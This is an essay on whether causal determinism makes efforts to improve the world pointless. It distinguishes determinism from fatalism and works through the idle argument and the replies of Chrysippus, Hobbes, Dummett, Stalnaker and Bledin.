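# Does determinism make it pointless to try to improve the world?

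## Determinism, fatalism and the objection that effort is pointless

Causal determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, the state of the world a thousand years ago and the laws of nature already settled who will win the next election, whether and when people will find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and whether a particular student will get up early on Saturday to work at a food bank. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what this would mean for freedom and blame. Many people outside philosophy have the more practical worry that effort is pointless if the past has already settled what they will do and what will come of it.

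The practical-consequence objection holds that effort and deliberation would be pointless if determinism were true, or if people believed it. This worry rarely stops people from doing everyday things like eating breakfast. It has more force for work that is unpleasant now and brings benefits only later, which describes most work to improve the world. Someone who gives away a tenth of their income, or spends a decade on a vaccine that may fail, makes a sacrifice now and may never see the result. If that result is already fixed, the sacrifice can seem pointless.

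### Determinism and fatalism

Carl Hoefer, a philosopher of physics, loosely defines determinism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* as the view that, given the way things are at some time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. On the stricter version, a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws, entails a complete description of the world at any later time. The description must cover the whole world because distant things can affect what happens here. Hoefer imagines a woman, Mary, who looks up at night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier, the light that caught her eye had not yet entered the solar system, so a description of the solar system alone would not have been enough to entail what she did.

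Determinism does not imply that anyone could predict the future. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace conflated the two when he imagined an intellect vast enough to calculate all of history from the present positions of things and the forces on them. Hoefer replies that no intelligence inside the world could have enough computing power to do that, and that even very simple deterministic systems can be unpredictable. On an ideal billiard table with a round obstacle, two shots with almost the same aim will follow very different paths after a few collisions. So a person deciding whether to make an effort cannot find out beforehand whether it will succeed.

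Fatalism, in the sense that matters most for effort, is the claim that outcomes will come about whatever anyone does. It is easy to confuse with determinism, but a medical case shows the difference. A woman with pneumonia calls a doctor, who prescribes an antibiotic that kills the bacteria, and she recovers. A determinist thinks that earlier events caused every step, including her call, and so settled her recovery in advance. On this view, the call was one of the causes of her recovery. A fatalist about the recovery agrees that it was settled in advance, but thinks she would have got better even if she had stayed in bed and called nobody.

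In *Fate, Fatalism, and Agency in Stoicism* (1999), Susan Sauvé Meyer, a historian of ancient philosophy, describes fatalism as the view that things are determined to happen independently of human choices, efforts and deliberations. She writes that inferring fatalism from determinism is a common fallacy among students thinking about determinism for the first time. Her notes retell two stories from Cicero's *On Fate* that show what a fatalist world would be like. Daphitas, fated to die by falling from a horse, avoids all horses and dies by falling off a rock called "the horse". A man fated to die by water gives up his career as a sailor and drowns in a stream. In both stories, the man's precautions change the circumstances of his death but do not prevent it.

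If events are fated, something must direct them toward their outcomes. Hoefer attributes fate to the will of gods, their foreknowledge, or some purpose built into the universe, and contrasts these with the ordinary unfolding of events under natural law. The laws that lead from the woman's infection to her recovery do not have her recovery as a purpose. Hoefer holds that neither determinism nor fatalism implies the other, since a god might fate a few events in a world whose laws are not deterministic, and a world could have deterministic laws without any fated events.

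Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis tested how often people confuse determinism with fatalism and other views in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*. They asked online participants to imagine a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including a man named John's decision to have French fries for lunch. In one group, 101 people then rated four fatalist statements, such as that John would have ended up with fries no matter what he tried to do, and 96 agreed with at least one. Over two experiments, 475 of 585 participants (81%) misread determinism as fatalism, as the view that wants and beliefs have no effect on action, or as leaving several futures open. The scoring was strict, because a single agreement counted as a mistake, and a careful reader might defend one of the fatalist statements, that there is "no sense in which" events could have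 gone differently. But when the researchers scored people on their average answers instead, 70% still failed. People who feel that determinism makes effort futile may well be reacting to fatalism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* explains that the everyday word means resignation before an event that seems inevitable, while philosophers usually use it for the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. Logical fatalists try to derive this view from the truth of predictions alone. Suppose that someone in 1900 predicted a sea battle for 1 January 2100, and that the battle takes place. Then the prediction was true in 1900, and it can seem to follow that nobody after 1900 ever had the power to prevent the battle. Aristotle discussed an argument of this kind and saw that, if its conclusion were true, people would have no need to deliberate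 or take trouble.

The usual reply is that a statement about the future can be true without the event being unavoidable. If John shaved this morning, then "John will shave this morning" was true last night, but he may still have had the power not to shave. If he had used that power, the statement would have been false all along. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), philosophers almost universally agree that people don't lack free will merely because there are truths about what they will do. Causal determinism needs separate treatment because it adds past causes and laws to those truths.

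There is also a religious version, the doctrine of divine predestination, on which God has decided in advance what will happen. This goes beyond foreknowledge, since a God who merely knows that Jones will mow his lawn on Saturday need not have made him do it. Derk Pereboom's *Free Will* lists the idea that the divine will causally determines everything, including human action, as one of the traditional reasons for doubting that anyone has free will. Lander University's textbook page *Varieties of Determinism* reserves the word "predeterminism" for the view that a supernatural power has foreordained all events in a causal sequence, much as a clockmaker winds a clock and lets it run. The word can also mean any view on which the whole future is already fixed, whether by causes, fate or God.

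Whether predestination makes effort pointless depends on how God is supposed to bring things about. If God ordained the woman's recovery by ordaining the phone call and the antibiotic, then her call helped cause her recovery, just as it does in the determinist's account. If God decreed that she would recover one way or another, whatever she did, then she is in the same position as Daphitas.

### Positions on free will

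Arguments about whether effort is pointless use terms from the older debate on free will, and some of these can mislead. A compatibilist thinks that people could have free will even if determinism were true, but need not believe that it is true. A libertarian, in a sense unrelated to politics, thinks that people have free will, that determinism would rule it out, and that determinism is therefore false. A hard determinist agrees that determinism would rule out free will, but thinks determinism is true and concludes that nobody has free will.

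Hard determinists are now rare even among philosophers who deny free will. Pereboom explains that most of these philosophers do not think we are in a position to know whether determinism is true. They think free will is impossible, or very unlikely, either way.

In these definitions, "free will" sometimes means leeway, the ability and opportunity to choose among real alternatives, and sometimes means whatever control a person needs in order to deserve blame or praise. Pereboom's definitions use a demanding notion of desert, on which a wrongdoer deserves to suffer simply for having knowingly done wrong, whether or not the suffering does any good. A sceptic who rejects that kind of desert can still hold a wrongdoer responsible in a forward-looking way, by asking him why he did it and hoping he will come to see the reasons against it. So "nobody has free will" can be a much narrower claim than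 it sounds, and it leaves room for trying to improve people and institutions.

Baron d'Holbach, an eighteenth-century hard determinist, compared a human being to a swimmer whom the current hurries forward whether he consents or not. In that picture the swimming contributes nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both compatibilists and incompatibilists (those who think determinism would rule out free will) widely regard this as a mistake. Even if determinism implies that earlier causes are sufficient to produce a person's choices, it does not follow that the person makes no choices or that those choices have no effects.

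### Five charges

A case for trying to improve the world requires only that some act would lead to a better outcome than not acting, that people can weigh that act against the alternatives, and that they have a reason to do it. They don't have to deserve credit for the act, and the chain of causes doesn't have to begin with them.

The practical-consequence objection is persuasive partly because it combines several complaints, each aimed at a different part of the case for trying to improve the world or at the person who would have to do it. The complaint about outcomes is that what is going to happen will happen whatever we do, so no act makes anything better. Its classic form is the ancient idle argument, which concludes that a sick person has no use for a doctor. The complaint about deliberation is that weighing options requires believing that more than one of them is open, which a determinist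 cannot consistently believe.

The charge about ownership is that effort is not really a person's own if it results from causes that were in place before their birth. The charge about obligation is that, since nobody ought to do what they cannot do, people who were determined not to help had no duty to help. The charge about motivation is a psychological prediction that people who believe in determinism will try less, whatever the arguments show.

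Someone can reject one of these charges and still accept the other. A person may be convinced that calling the doctor cures the patient and still feel that the patient's good sense in calling came from her upbringing and was not her own achievement. An example from Hoefer shows why this feeling survives. Ted goes to the fridge for a beer during a televised football game. If the causes are that he saw the game was on, remembered enjoying other Saturdays like this one and felt a bit thirsty, they look like his own reasons. If the cause is the state of the world in 1900 together with the laws of nature, Ted seems to play no part, although both descriptions can be correct. A reply to the charge about outcomes does not address the concern of someone troubled by the second description. People who raise the objection may so often find the answers beside the point because they get a reply about consequences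 when they were asking about authorship, or the reverse.

The charge about motivation also needs different evidence from the others. Experiments on people's behaviour bear on it directly, but they could not show that an obligation exists or that deliberation is coherent. A sound philosophical answer to the other charges could still leave believers in determinism as unmotivated as before.

### Bad consequences and physical chance

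Even if believing in determinism did take away people's will to help each other, that would not be evidence that the belief is false. It would be a reason to worry about the belief, and perhaps to be careful about how one teaches it. David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, complained that no way of arguing is more common, or more blameworthy, than trying to refute a hypothesis by its dangerous consequences for religion and morality. He thought that an opinion that leads to absurdities is certainly false, but that a dangerous one may be true.

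Hume's exception for absurdities still leaves critics of determinism a legitimate way to argue against it. If determinism entailed that nobody ever has a reason to do anything, then a person who was surer of having reasons than of determinism could fairly conclude that determinism is false. The unpleasantness of the result would play no part in the argument. But the critic has to establish the entailment first, and most of the dispute over deliberation and obligation is about whether it holds. The charge about motivation cannot be used this way, because how people react to a belief does not follow from the content of the belief.

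Physics has not settled whether determinism is true, although quantum mechanics is popularly understood to have replaced it with chance. Pereboom describes three realist interpretations of the theory. In David Bohm's, hidden variables fix every outcome. In Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber's, particles undergo genuinely random collapses. Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation is deterministic, although outcomes look like chance to an observer inside any one world. Even if the random interpretation is right, the randomness may be negligible at the scale of brain cells, for much the same reason that bridge engineers can ignore it. Pereboom remarks that if earlier causes made each of our actions 99.9% probable, the difference from determinism would have no practical importance.

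The deeper difficulty is that chance does not give a person control. Pereboom describes someone torn between a moral motive for doing something and a selfish motive against it, with the two in rough balance. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give her bonus to a malaria charity. If her decision is undetermined, everything about her up to that moment, including her character, values and thinking, leaves the two decisions about equally probable, so nothing about her settles which one occurs. Pereboom calls this the disappearing agent argument because the agent is missing when the decision has to be settled. Some libertarians reply that the agent herself settles it, rather than any event inside her. If they are right, her control comes from that special power, and physical randomness only leaves room for it.

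More chance in the world could also make it harder to improve. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a section of the *Enquiry*, Hume points out how much ordinary action relies on regular connections between motives and conduct. A poor craftsman takes his goods to market because he expects a reasonable price to bring buyers. A prisoner who wants to escape works on the stone and iron of his cell rather than on the gaoler, whose character he judges harder to bend. Hume adds that politics could not be a science if laws and forms of government had no uniform influence on society. Reformers rely on the same regularity when they draft a law or pay for a clinic, because they expect people to respond in fairly dependable ways.

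## The idle argument and the reply that outcomes depend on means

The charge that outcomes will come whatever we do is older than the Stoics, who became its main target. Aristotle came close to it in chapter 9 of *De Interpretatione*, his treatise on statements, when he remarked that if the argument from true predictions worked, nobody would need to deliberate or take trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* quotes this remark along with Aristotle's parenthetical explanation that people take trouble because they think a result will follow if they act in a certain way and won't if they don't.

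"Necessary" in this argument means inevitable, or beyond anyone's power to affect. Aristotle's examples are mathematical truths, the movements of the heavens and the past, which nobody deliberates about. He thought it obvious that human affairs are different, because people often deliberate, act on their decision and bring about what would not otherwise have happened. On the most common reading, he escaped the argument by denying that statements about such events are true or false beforehand. The Stoics could not accept this reply, because they held that every statement is true or false and that every event has causes that determine it.

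### The argument premise by premise

The full argument comes from Cicero, in *On Fate*, a conversation set shortly after Julius Caesar's death. Philosophers called it the *argos logos*, or idle argument, because anyone who gave in to it would do nothing at all in life. Origen, a Christian theologian of the third century AD, gives a nearly identical version in *Against Celsus*. Both present it as something one might say to a sick person:

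1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The idle argument also applies outside medicine. Soto (2024), in *El argumento perezoso y la respuesta de Crisipo*, replaces the recovery with a promotion at work and the call to the doctor with working well. Someone who opposes all effort could similarly make the outcome the end of malaria and the action a donation to buy bed nets.

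The phrase "whether or not" has two meanings in the argument. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?*, points out that it means the patient doesn't need the doctor if she will recover, and that the doctor can't save her if she won't. So to call the doctor's visit idle is to deny that both of these are true: she will recover if she calls the doctor, and she won't if she doesn't. Aristotle ascribed the same two beliefs to anyone who takes trouble over something.

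Ferreira also notes that the argument has a valid form, so anyone who rejects its conclusion that calling a doctor is pointless has to deny a premise. The Stoics accepted that either recovery or its opposite is fated, because they thought everything is. That left them to dispute the two conditional premises, which contain "whether or not". Origen suggested that something was wrong with these premises by giving a parallel argument: if you are fated to have children, you will have them whether or not you sleep with a woman, so there is no point in sleeping with one. Such a parody shows that the reasoning goes wrong somewhere but doesn't identify the error.

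### Chrysippus on co-fated events

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, tried to find the flaw in the idle argument. He divided events into simple ones, which will happen whatever anyone does, and complex ones, which happen only in conjunction with something else. He described the complex ones with a word translated as "co-fated". Suppose it is fated that Laius will have a son, Oedipus. Nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because fate includes both his sleeping with her and the birth. Cicero adds that someone who hears that Milo will wrestle at Olympia would be wrong to infer that he will wrestle with or without an opponent. A patient who reasons that she will recover with or without a doctor makes the same mistake, since calling the doctor is just as fated as recovering.

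More examples survive from the second book of Chrysippus's lost work on fate, which the Epicurean critic Diogenianus cites in passages that the church historian Eusebius excerpted. A coat's survival is fated together with its owner's taking care of it, and a man's escape from his enemies is fated together with his running away from them. In the best example, someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without taking a blow. It would be absurd to conclude that he might as well fight with his hands down, because the forecaster made the prediction on the basis that Hegesarchus guards himself so well. If he dropped his guard because of the prediction, he would remove the reason for believing it.

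These examples are not equally good. Wrestling requires an opponent by definition, and no one in Chrysippus's day could father a child without intercourse, but people do recover from illnesses without seeing a doctor. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, concludes that Chrysippus must have meant any condition an outcome needed in the actual circumstances, not only conditions it requires in every possible case. On this reading, the premise that a patient fated to recover will recover whether or not she calls a doctor is false of anyone who recovers through treatment. The matching premise about patients fated not to recover is false of anyone who dies for lack of treatment. Soto reads Chrysippus as rejecting both premises.

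Chrysippus did not show, or need to show, that every effort is worthwhile. Some colds clear up on their own and some diseases have no treatment, so for some patients one of the conditionals is true and calling a doctor is wasted effort. But identifying those patients takes medical knowledge, because you can't tell just from the fact that an outcome is fated whether a doctor would help.

All of this presupposes that fate works through ordinary causes. The Stoics said that their fate belonged to physics, not superstition. On their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, God fates a man's recovery from cancer by ordering the world from the beginning so that a series of causes, including his going for treatment, leads to it. Causes can then have settled his recovery even though he would have died without treatment. In the stories of Daphitas and the sailor, by contrast, the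 fated outcome happens in another way when the victim takes precautions. Chrysippus would have had no reply if fate worked like that, since those men's precautions really were useless.

One ancient comparison suggests that the Stoics sometimes thought of fate in that second way, though the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that this is probably a misreading, at least for Chrysippus. Hippolytus, an early Christian writer, reports that Zeno, the founder of the school, and Chrysippus both likened a human being to a dog tied to a cart. A willing dog follows, and the cart drags an unwilling one to the same place. The encyclopedia's reason for doubt is that deliberation would be futile if outcomes arrived regardless of it, and Chrysippus plainly denied that they do. On its reading, the comparison means that nobody can defeat a plan that already includes their attempts to defy it, and that people who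 try only make themselves miserable.

Cicero's example of a simple event is a problem too. It is that Socrates will die on a particular day whatever he does, not just that he will die, as any mortal must. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls the example inapt because the time of Socrates' death obviously depended on what he did. David Sedley, a historian of ancient philosophy, has defended it. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates dreams in prison that he will die on the third day. Sedley supposes that fate would have brought about his death that day even if he had escaped, either through illness on the run or through recapture by the Athenians.

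Susanne Bobzien, whose *Determinism and Freedom in Stoic Philosophy* (1998) is the fullest modern study, objects that this would undermine the reply. If some dated, particular outcomes are simple and nobody can tell which, the patient may say that her death from this disease could be one of them, and stay in bed. Bobzien suspects that Cicero or his source garbled an example that originally said only that Socrates would die. Ferreira proposes instead that "simple" and "complex" apply to descriptions of events, so that a vague description leaves out the causes and a fuller one includes them. Bobzien's worry matters most to anyone deciding whether to make an effort, but it doesn't arise for causal determinism. If earlier states of the world and the laws of nature fix everything, no outcome is guaranteed independently of the events leading up to it. For example, if a vaccine exists in ten years,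 it will be because people designed it and ran the trials.

### Carneades and Alexander

Cicero shows that the idle argument can be stated in terms of truth instead of fate. If it has always been true that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if it has always been false, you will not recover either way. This version would apply even to people who reject determinism, as long as they think that statements about the future are already true or false. Carneades, who headed Plato's Academy in the second century BC during its sceptical period, replied that the recovery makes the earlier prediction true, but that the prediction's truth does not help to produce the recovery. The patient's decision and the doctor's treatment still produce it.

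Carneades thought the idle argument was carelessly put together, and offered what Cicero considered an honest replacement. He argued that if everything happens through antecedent causes, then all events form a closely knit web, so everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, he said, so not everything happens by fate. Carneades used to argue positions to make people suspend judgment, and O'Keefe thinks he probably didn't endorse this one.

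This argument is about control and has no bearing on whether doctors are useful. The Stoics denied that people need the power to choose between opposite actions in order to act effectively. On their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who lacks the ability not to seek treatment can still be cured by it. Carneades' supporters may be right that he is not free, but they would need a further argument to show that seeking treatment was pointless.

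Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian who wrote around AD 200, applied the idle argument to deliberation and effort. He says that if prior causes determine everything we do, as they make a stone fall, then we gain nothing by deliberating, because we must do what we would have done without it. Elsewhere he predicts that people who believe in fate will give up whatever takes hard work and choose easy pleasures, because they think that what must happen will happen anyway. Chrysippus's reply applies to both arguments. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person thinks over a job offer and accepts it. Even if causes determined that she would accept, her thinking was one of them, and without it she might have turned the job down on impulse.

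Hildebrandt thinks Alexander did better with a third version, about the risks of belief. Suppose we cannot find out whether Stoic determinism is true. Alexander says that if it is true and we reject it, our mistake is only in words, because we will do what we were always going to do. If it is false and we accept it, we may become lazy and fail to do things we ought to do, so it is safer not to believe it. Since Alexander does not claim that action is useless in a determined world, showing that action is useful there does not refute him.

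His reason for expecting laziness is weak, though, as Hildebrandt says. He assumes that believers will think their actions make no difference, but most people could presumably follow Chrysippus's explanation of why that is wrong. She gives two better reasons. People may doubt that their actions are up to them if causes outside them formed their characters. They may also doubt that a particular effort matters, because nobody can know in advance which acts are co-fated with the outcome they want. A child in a pond may drown unless you wade in, or someone else may rescue her, or she may get hold of a log. Either doubt could make people lazy even if it is mistaken, as long as it is reasonable enough to influence ordinary people.

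The other side of the argument has a flaw that is harder to repair. Alexander says that wrongly rejecting determinism does no practical harm, because we would have done the same things anyway. This is the idle argument applied to beliefs. In a determined world, a person's beliefs are among the causes of what she does, so a false belief can still do harm. Hildebrandt herself observes that a true belief in determinism could also make people lazy, and that it would then have been better if they had not held it. The wager therefore depends on how believing or disbelieving in determinism changes people's behaviour. Alexander offered no evidence about that, and he left out the possible benefits of the belief, such as the happiness the Stoics hoped people would gain by learning to want only what happens.

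### Disagreements about what the reply achieves

Modern scholars disagree about which objection Chrysippus was answering. Bobzien thinks Cicero, Origen and Diogenianus all report the same reply to the idle argument. Diogenianus says Chrysippus was answering the charge that fate destroys our *prothumia*, or readiness to act, which Bobzien takes to be the opposite of idleness. Ferreira points out that the full phrase in Diogenianus describes a readiness that comes from ourselves and has to do with blame, praise and exhortation, none of which Cicero or Origen mentions in reporting the idle argument.

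Ferreira therefore reconstructs a different objection. The objection is that people deserve praise or blame only for outcomes that depend on them, and an outcome depends on someone only if it would follow from their acting and would not follow from their failing to act. If determinism is true, no outcome meets that condition, so nobody deserves praise or blame. The claim that no outcome meets the condition is the conclusion of the idle argument, which is why Chrysippus could use the same reply against both. Ferreira thinks this also explains the choice of examples, since we praise a boxer for keeping his guard up but nobody praises Milo for having an opponent.

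The reconstruction is conjectural, since Diogenianus does not state the objection he has in mind. If it is right, Chrysippus saw that the same mistake, treating outcomes as independent of what people do, could lead to two separate objections. Correcting that mistake doesn't settle whether praise and blame require something more, such as the ability to do otherwise or having formed one's own character.

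The other dispute is over motivation. Soto accepts that Chrysippus defeats the idle argument as an objection to the Stoics, because it works only against a fatalist who disconnects the future from the present. But he finds the reply disappointing. The question is why anyone would be moved to act if the future is inevitable, and Chrysippus answers, in effect, that the motivation is fated along with the action. Soto considers this circular, because Chrysippus tells us that people will be motivated but doesn't explain why they should be. He reports that Marcelo Boeri and Ricardo Salles have a similar reservation, at least on behalf of readers who already believe that our actions must be contingent if we are to be their true authors. Even so, Boeri and Salles think the reply refutes the claim that effort makes no sense if fatalism is correct. Bobzien thinks Chrysippus needed only to show that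 the action is in the agent's control and plausibly a necessary condition of the result.

Soto asks for more than a reply to the idle argument has to provide. A sick woman who wants to live already has a motive for calling the doctor. The idle argument was meant to show that calling could not get her what she wants. Once Chrysippus has shown that it could, her wish to live is motive enough, and he doesn't have to supply a special one for people who believe in fate. He cannot help a woman who understands all this and still feels no inclination to call, but her trouble may have nothing to do with determinism.

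Tad Brennan, another scholar of Stoicism, makes a stronger objection. According to Hildebrandt, he argues that in a world of fate it makes no sense to choose the act most likely to bring about what you want, since the outcome is already set and you cannot change its likelihood. Hildebrandt suggests on the Stoics' behalf that people might choose such acts anyway, to act in keeping with their desires and characters. That reply seems to concede too much. The patient doesn't know the outcome, but she does know that people with her symptoms recover more often when they get treatment. Brennan's objection would have force if her outcome had been set regardless of whether she calls, which Chrysippus denies.

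### If deciding is fated too

Chrysippus's reply faces an obvious objection. The patient may grant that her recovery depends on calling the doctor, but argue that whether she calls is fated too. If she is fated to call, she will call whether or not she decides to, and if she is fated not to call, deciding to call won't change that. So she may as well stop worrying about the decision and see what happens.

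This is the idle argument moved back one step, with the call in place of the recovery and the decision in place of the doctor. The same reply applies. People ordinarily call doctors because they decide to, so the call is co-fated with the decision. A patient who waits to see what fate has in store does not find out what she would have done anyway, because waiting is itself something she does, and it usually ends with nobody calling. If she objects that her decision was also fated and asks why she should bother to think about it, the reply is the same. However often she repeats the question, she never reaches an event that would have happened whether or not its causes did.

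Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known early modern version of this answer. In 1645 he debated free will in Paris with John Bramhall, the Anglican bishop of Derry, and his written reply, *Of Liberty and Necessity*, was published in 1654. Bramhall had argued that if all actions are necessary, then laws are unjust, and consultation, advice, study and medicine are in vain. Hobbes answered that when causes determine that a man will choose one thing over another, they also determine what will make him choose it, which is mostly his deliberation. Calling the deliberation useless would therefore mean calling a cause useless because it produces its effect.

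Hobbes also thought Bramhall was inferring that if I must do this rather than that, I will do it even if I don't deliberate. He compared this to saying that if I am going to live until tomorrow, I will do so even if I run myself through with a sword today. He likewise argued that a law against theft is not superfluous just because people's conduct is necessary, since the law helps cause them not to steal.

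He even claimed that consultation is less in vain the more strictly it necessitates the choice. There is a good reason for this, since a looser connection between thinking and choosing would leave more to luck. Suppose a health minister spends a month studying which of two vaccines to buy. The month is well spent if her conclusion reliably determines which order she signs. It is worth less if there is some chance that she will sign the other order despite what she has learned.

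Hobbes successfully answers the charge that deliberation has no effect, even if the deliberation is itself fated. Thinking sometimes changes nothing, as when someone agonises over a choice that habit has already made, but that happens whether or not determinism is true. His answer does not resolve a different difficulty, which Brennan raises against Chrysippus as well. The minister has two orders on her desk. If she is a determinist, she believes that existing causes make it impossible for her to sign one of them, although she doesn't know which. Hobbes can explain why her study will affect which one she signs, but he has not explained how she can seriously consider signing each while believing that she cannot sign one of them. Hildebrandt suggests that Chrysippus could call both options possible in the sense that nothing except the minister's own nature prevents her from taking either. Whether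 that sense of "possible" is enough for deliberation is still disputed.

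## Why the idle argument does not follow

Chrysippus denied that a patient who is fated to recover will recover whether or not she calls a doctor. A fatalist can reply that if she is going to recover, then she is going to recover, and adding "whether or not she calls a doctor" changes nothing. Read this way, the premise is a logical truth, like the statement that if it will rain tomorrow then it will rain tomorrow, whatever the forecast.

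A blog post, *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005), objects to this defence on the grounds that logical truths alone cannot support a substantive conclusion. "Calling a doctor is futile" is substantive, because it means the call does not affect whether the patient recovers. So if the fatalist's premises are trivially true, the mistake must come in a later step. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1960s about which step, and their proposals help to explain why the reasoning can still seem right to someone who accepts everything Chrysippus said about boxers and coats.

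### Dummett's air raid

The British philosopher Michael Dummett, in *Bringing About the Past* (1964), discusses a version of the argument that was popular in London during the wartime bombing. The siren sounds and he sets off for the shelter, but a fatalist tells him not to bother:

1. Either you will die in this raid or you will survive it.
2. If you will die, you will die whatever precautions you take.
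3. If you will survive, you will survive whatever precautions you neglect.
4. So if you will die, any precautions you take will be ineffective.
5. So if you will survive, any precautions you take will be superfluous.
6. So there is no point in taking precautions.

Londoners even applied this reasoning to individual bombs. They said that a bomb that was going to kill you "had your number on it", so there was no point in hiding from that bomb or any other.

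Some philosophers reject line 1 of the argument by denying that statements about the future are already true or false, a view many scholars attribute to Aristotle. Dummett thinks this only delays the fatalist. People who take this view usually say that such a statement becomes true or false when the time comes, so the fatalist can restart the argument from the claim that, once the raid is over, the prediction of your death must turn out either true or false.

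Lines 2 and 3 both have the form "if p, then if q, then p". Some uses of "if" make every statement of that form true, so Dummett accepts both lines. He also accepts line 4, since anyone who dies in the raid took no precautions that worked. This helps the fatalist less than it seems to, because it is also true of someone who died for lack of precautions.

Dummett finds the fallacy in the reasoning that leads to line 5. The precautions may be what saves him, so his survival can't show that he didn't need them. He calls precautions capable of being effective when it is true both that he will survive if he takes them and that he will die if he doesn't. The fatalist has shown that if Dummett is going to survive, then he will survive if he takes no precautions. But on any use of "if" that makes line 3 automatically true, "he will survive if he takes no precautions" is compatible with "he will die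 if he takes no precautions", though the two sound contradictory.

The simplest such use comes from elementary logic, where "if A, then B" rules out only the case in which A is true and B is false. Suppose Dummett goes to the shelter and survives. Then "he takes no precautions" is false, so every conditional that begins with it is true. "If he takes no precautions, he will survive" and "if he takes no precautions, he will die" are both true, so the fatalist cannot use one to refute the other.

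The fatalist could switch to a stronger "if", about what would have happened without the precautions. The two statements would then conflict, but line 3 would no longer be automatically true, because a man can survive a raid that would have killed him in the open. No single meaning of "if" supports every step to line 6.

But if "if" is as weak as the fatalist needs it to be, Dummett's definition makes it far too easy for a precaution to count as capable of being effective. A man who wears lucky socks and survives would satisfy both halves of the definition, since "if he doesn't wear them, he will die" is true just because he wears them. So the definition does not explain what it is for a precaution to work, but it does show that the fatalist has not proved that precautions fail.

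Dummett knew that his reply could do no more than this. His main subject was whether it is absurd to try to affect the past, and he imagines a chief who dances to make the young men of his tribe brave on a lion hunt. The chief keeps dancing during their two-day journey home. Someone tells him that the men have already been brave or already been cowardly, so his dancing is either superfluous or fruitless. The chief can answer as Dummett answered the fatalist, but this doesn't make the dancing effective. To have a reason to dance, he needs evidence that his dancing is correlated with the young men's bravery. The Londoner likewise needs evidence that people in shelters die less often than people at home, but he can easily get it. The idle argument was supposed to make such evidence irrelevant by proving in advance that no precaution could matter.

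### Reasoning inside a supposition

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in *Indicative Conditionals* (1975), thought Dummett was roughly right but had not explained why anyone finds the argument convincing. Its appeal needs explaining because it has lasted so long. Buller (1995), in *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism*, notes that philosophers were still discussing it in the 1990s. Dummett's account would explain the appeal if English had two senses of "if" and people switched between them without noticing, but Stalnaker doubted that they do.

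Stalnaker distinguished valid arguments from reasonable inferences. An argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. An inference is reasonable if, in any conversation where it is appropriate to assert or suppose the premises, anyone who accepts them is committed to the conclusion. Suppose a detective says that either the butler or the gardener did it, and infers that if the butler didn't, the gardener did. Anyone who accepts the premise without knowing which of them is guilty has to accept the conclusion. But Stalnaker says the inference isn't valid, because the premise might be true only because the butler did it, and that doesn't settle anything about the gardener.

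Both halves of the fatalist's argument are reasonable in this sense. Suppose I accept that I will survive the raid, and I haven't yet decided whether to take precautions. Then I survive in every possibility I am still considering, including those in which I take none. So I should accept that I will survive if I take no precautions, and conclude that precautions are unnecessary. If I instead accept that I will die, the same reasoning leads me to conclude that precautions are ineffective.

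These inferences are not valid. On Stalnaker's theory, "if A, then B" is true when B is true in the possible situation that is most like the actual one except that A holds. If the shelter saves me, then I will survive, but in the most similar situation in which I stay at home, I may die. I could not reasonably have accepted this while supposing that I would survive, but it would still be a fact about the raid.

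Stalnaker therefore puts the mistake in the last step, where the fatalist combines the two halves. That step uses proof by cases: if either A or B is true, C follows from A, and D follows from B, then either C or D is true. This works when the inferences from A to C and from B to D are valid, because whichever of A and B is true guarantees its conclusion, but not when they are only reasonable.

Suppose a coin is lying under a cup. If I accepted that it was heads up, it would be reasonable for me to bet my savings on heads, and if I accepted that it was tails up, it would be reasonable to bet them on tails. The coin is certainly one or the other, but it isn't reasonable for me to bet my savings on either, because I don't know which. The fatalist makes the same mistake as someone who bets anyway, by assuming that conclusions I could draw if I knew the outcome still hold when I don't.

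### The air raid in numbers

Justin Bledin, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, looks at a version of the argument that is harder to fault, because it does not say that precautions are useless. It says only that you would be better off without them. The siren sounds while you are eating supper, and the fatalist reasons as follows:

1. If you will die in the raid, you are better off staying where you are than taking precautions.
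2. If you will survive, you are better off staying where you are than taking precautions.
3. So, whether or not you will die, you are better off staying where you are.
4. So you are better off staying where you are.

The premises are plausible. If you are going to die, it is better to die having finished supper than after going out into the cold. If you are going to survive, it is better to survive without going out.

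Bledin tests the argument on a case with numbers. There may be a large bomb nearby, a small bomb or no bomb. You think each has a probability of one third, and your choice has no effect on which it is. A large bomb will kill you even if you are in the shelter. A small bomb will kill you only if you stay at home. Surviving is worth 100 points, dying is worth −100, and going to the shelter subtracts 1 point.

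| | Large bomb | Small bomb | No bomb | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take shelter | −101 | 99 | 99 | 32.3 |
| Stay at home | −100 | −100 | 100 | −33.3 |

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking shelter has an expected value of (−101 + 99 + 99) ÷ 3, or about 32.3. Staying at home has an expected value of (−100 − 100 + 100) ÷ 3, or about −33.3. So taking shelter is better by almost 66 points, and line 4 is false.

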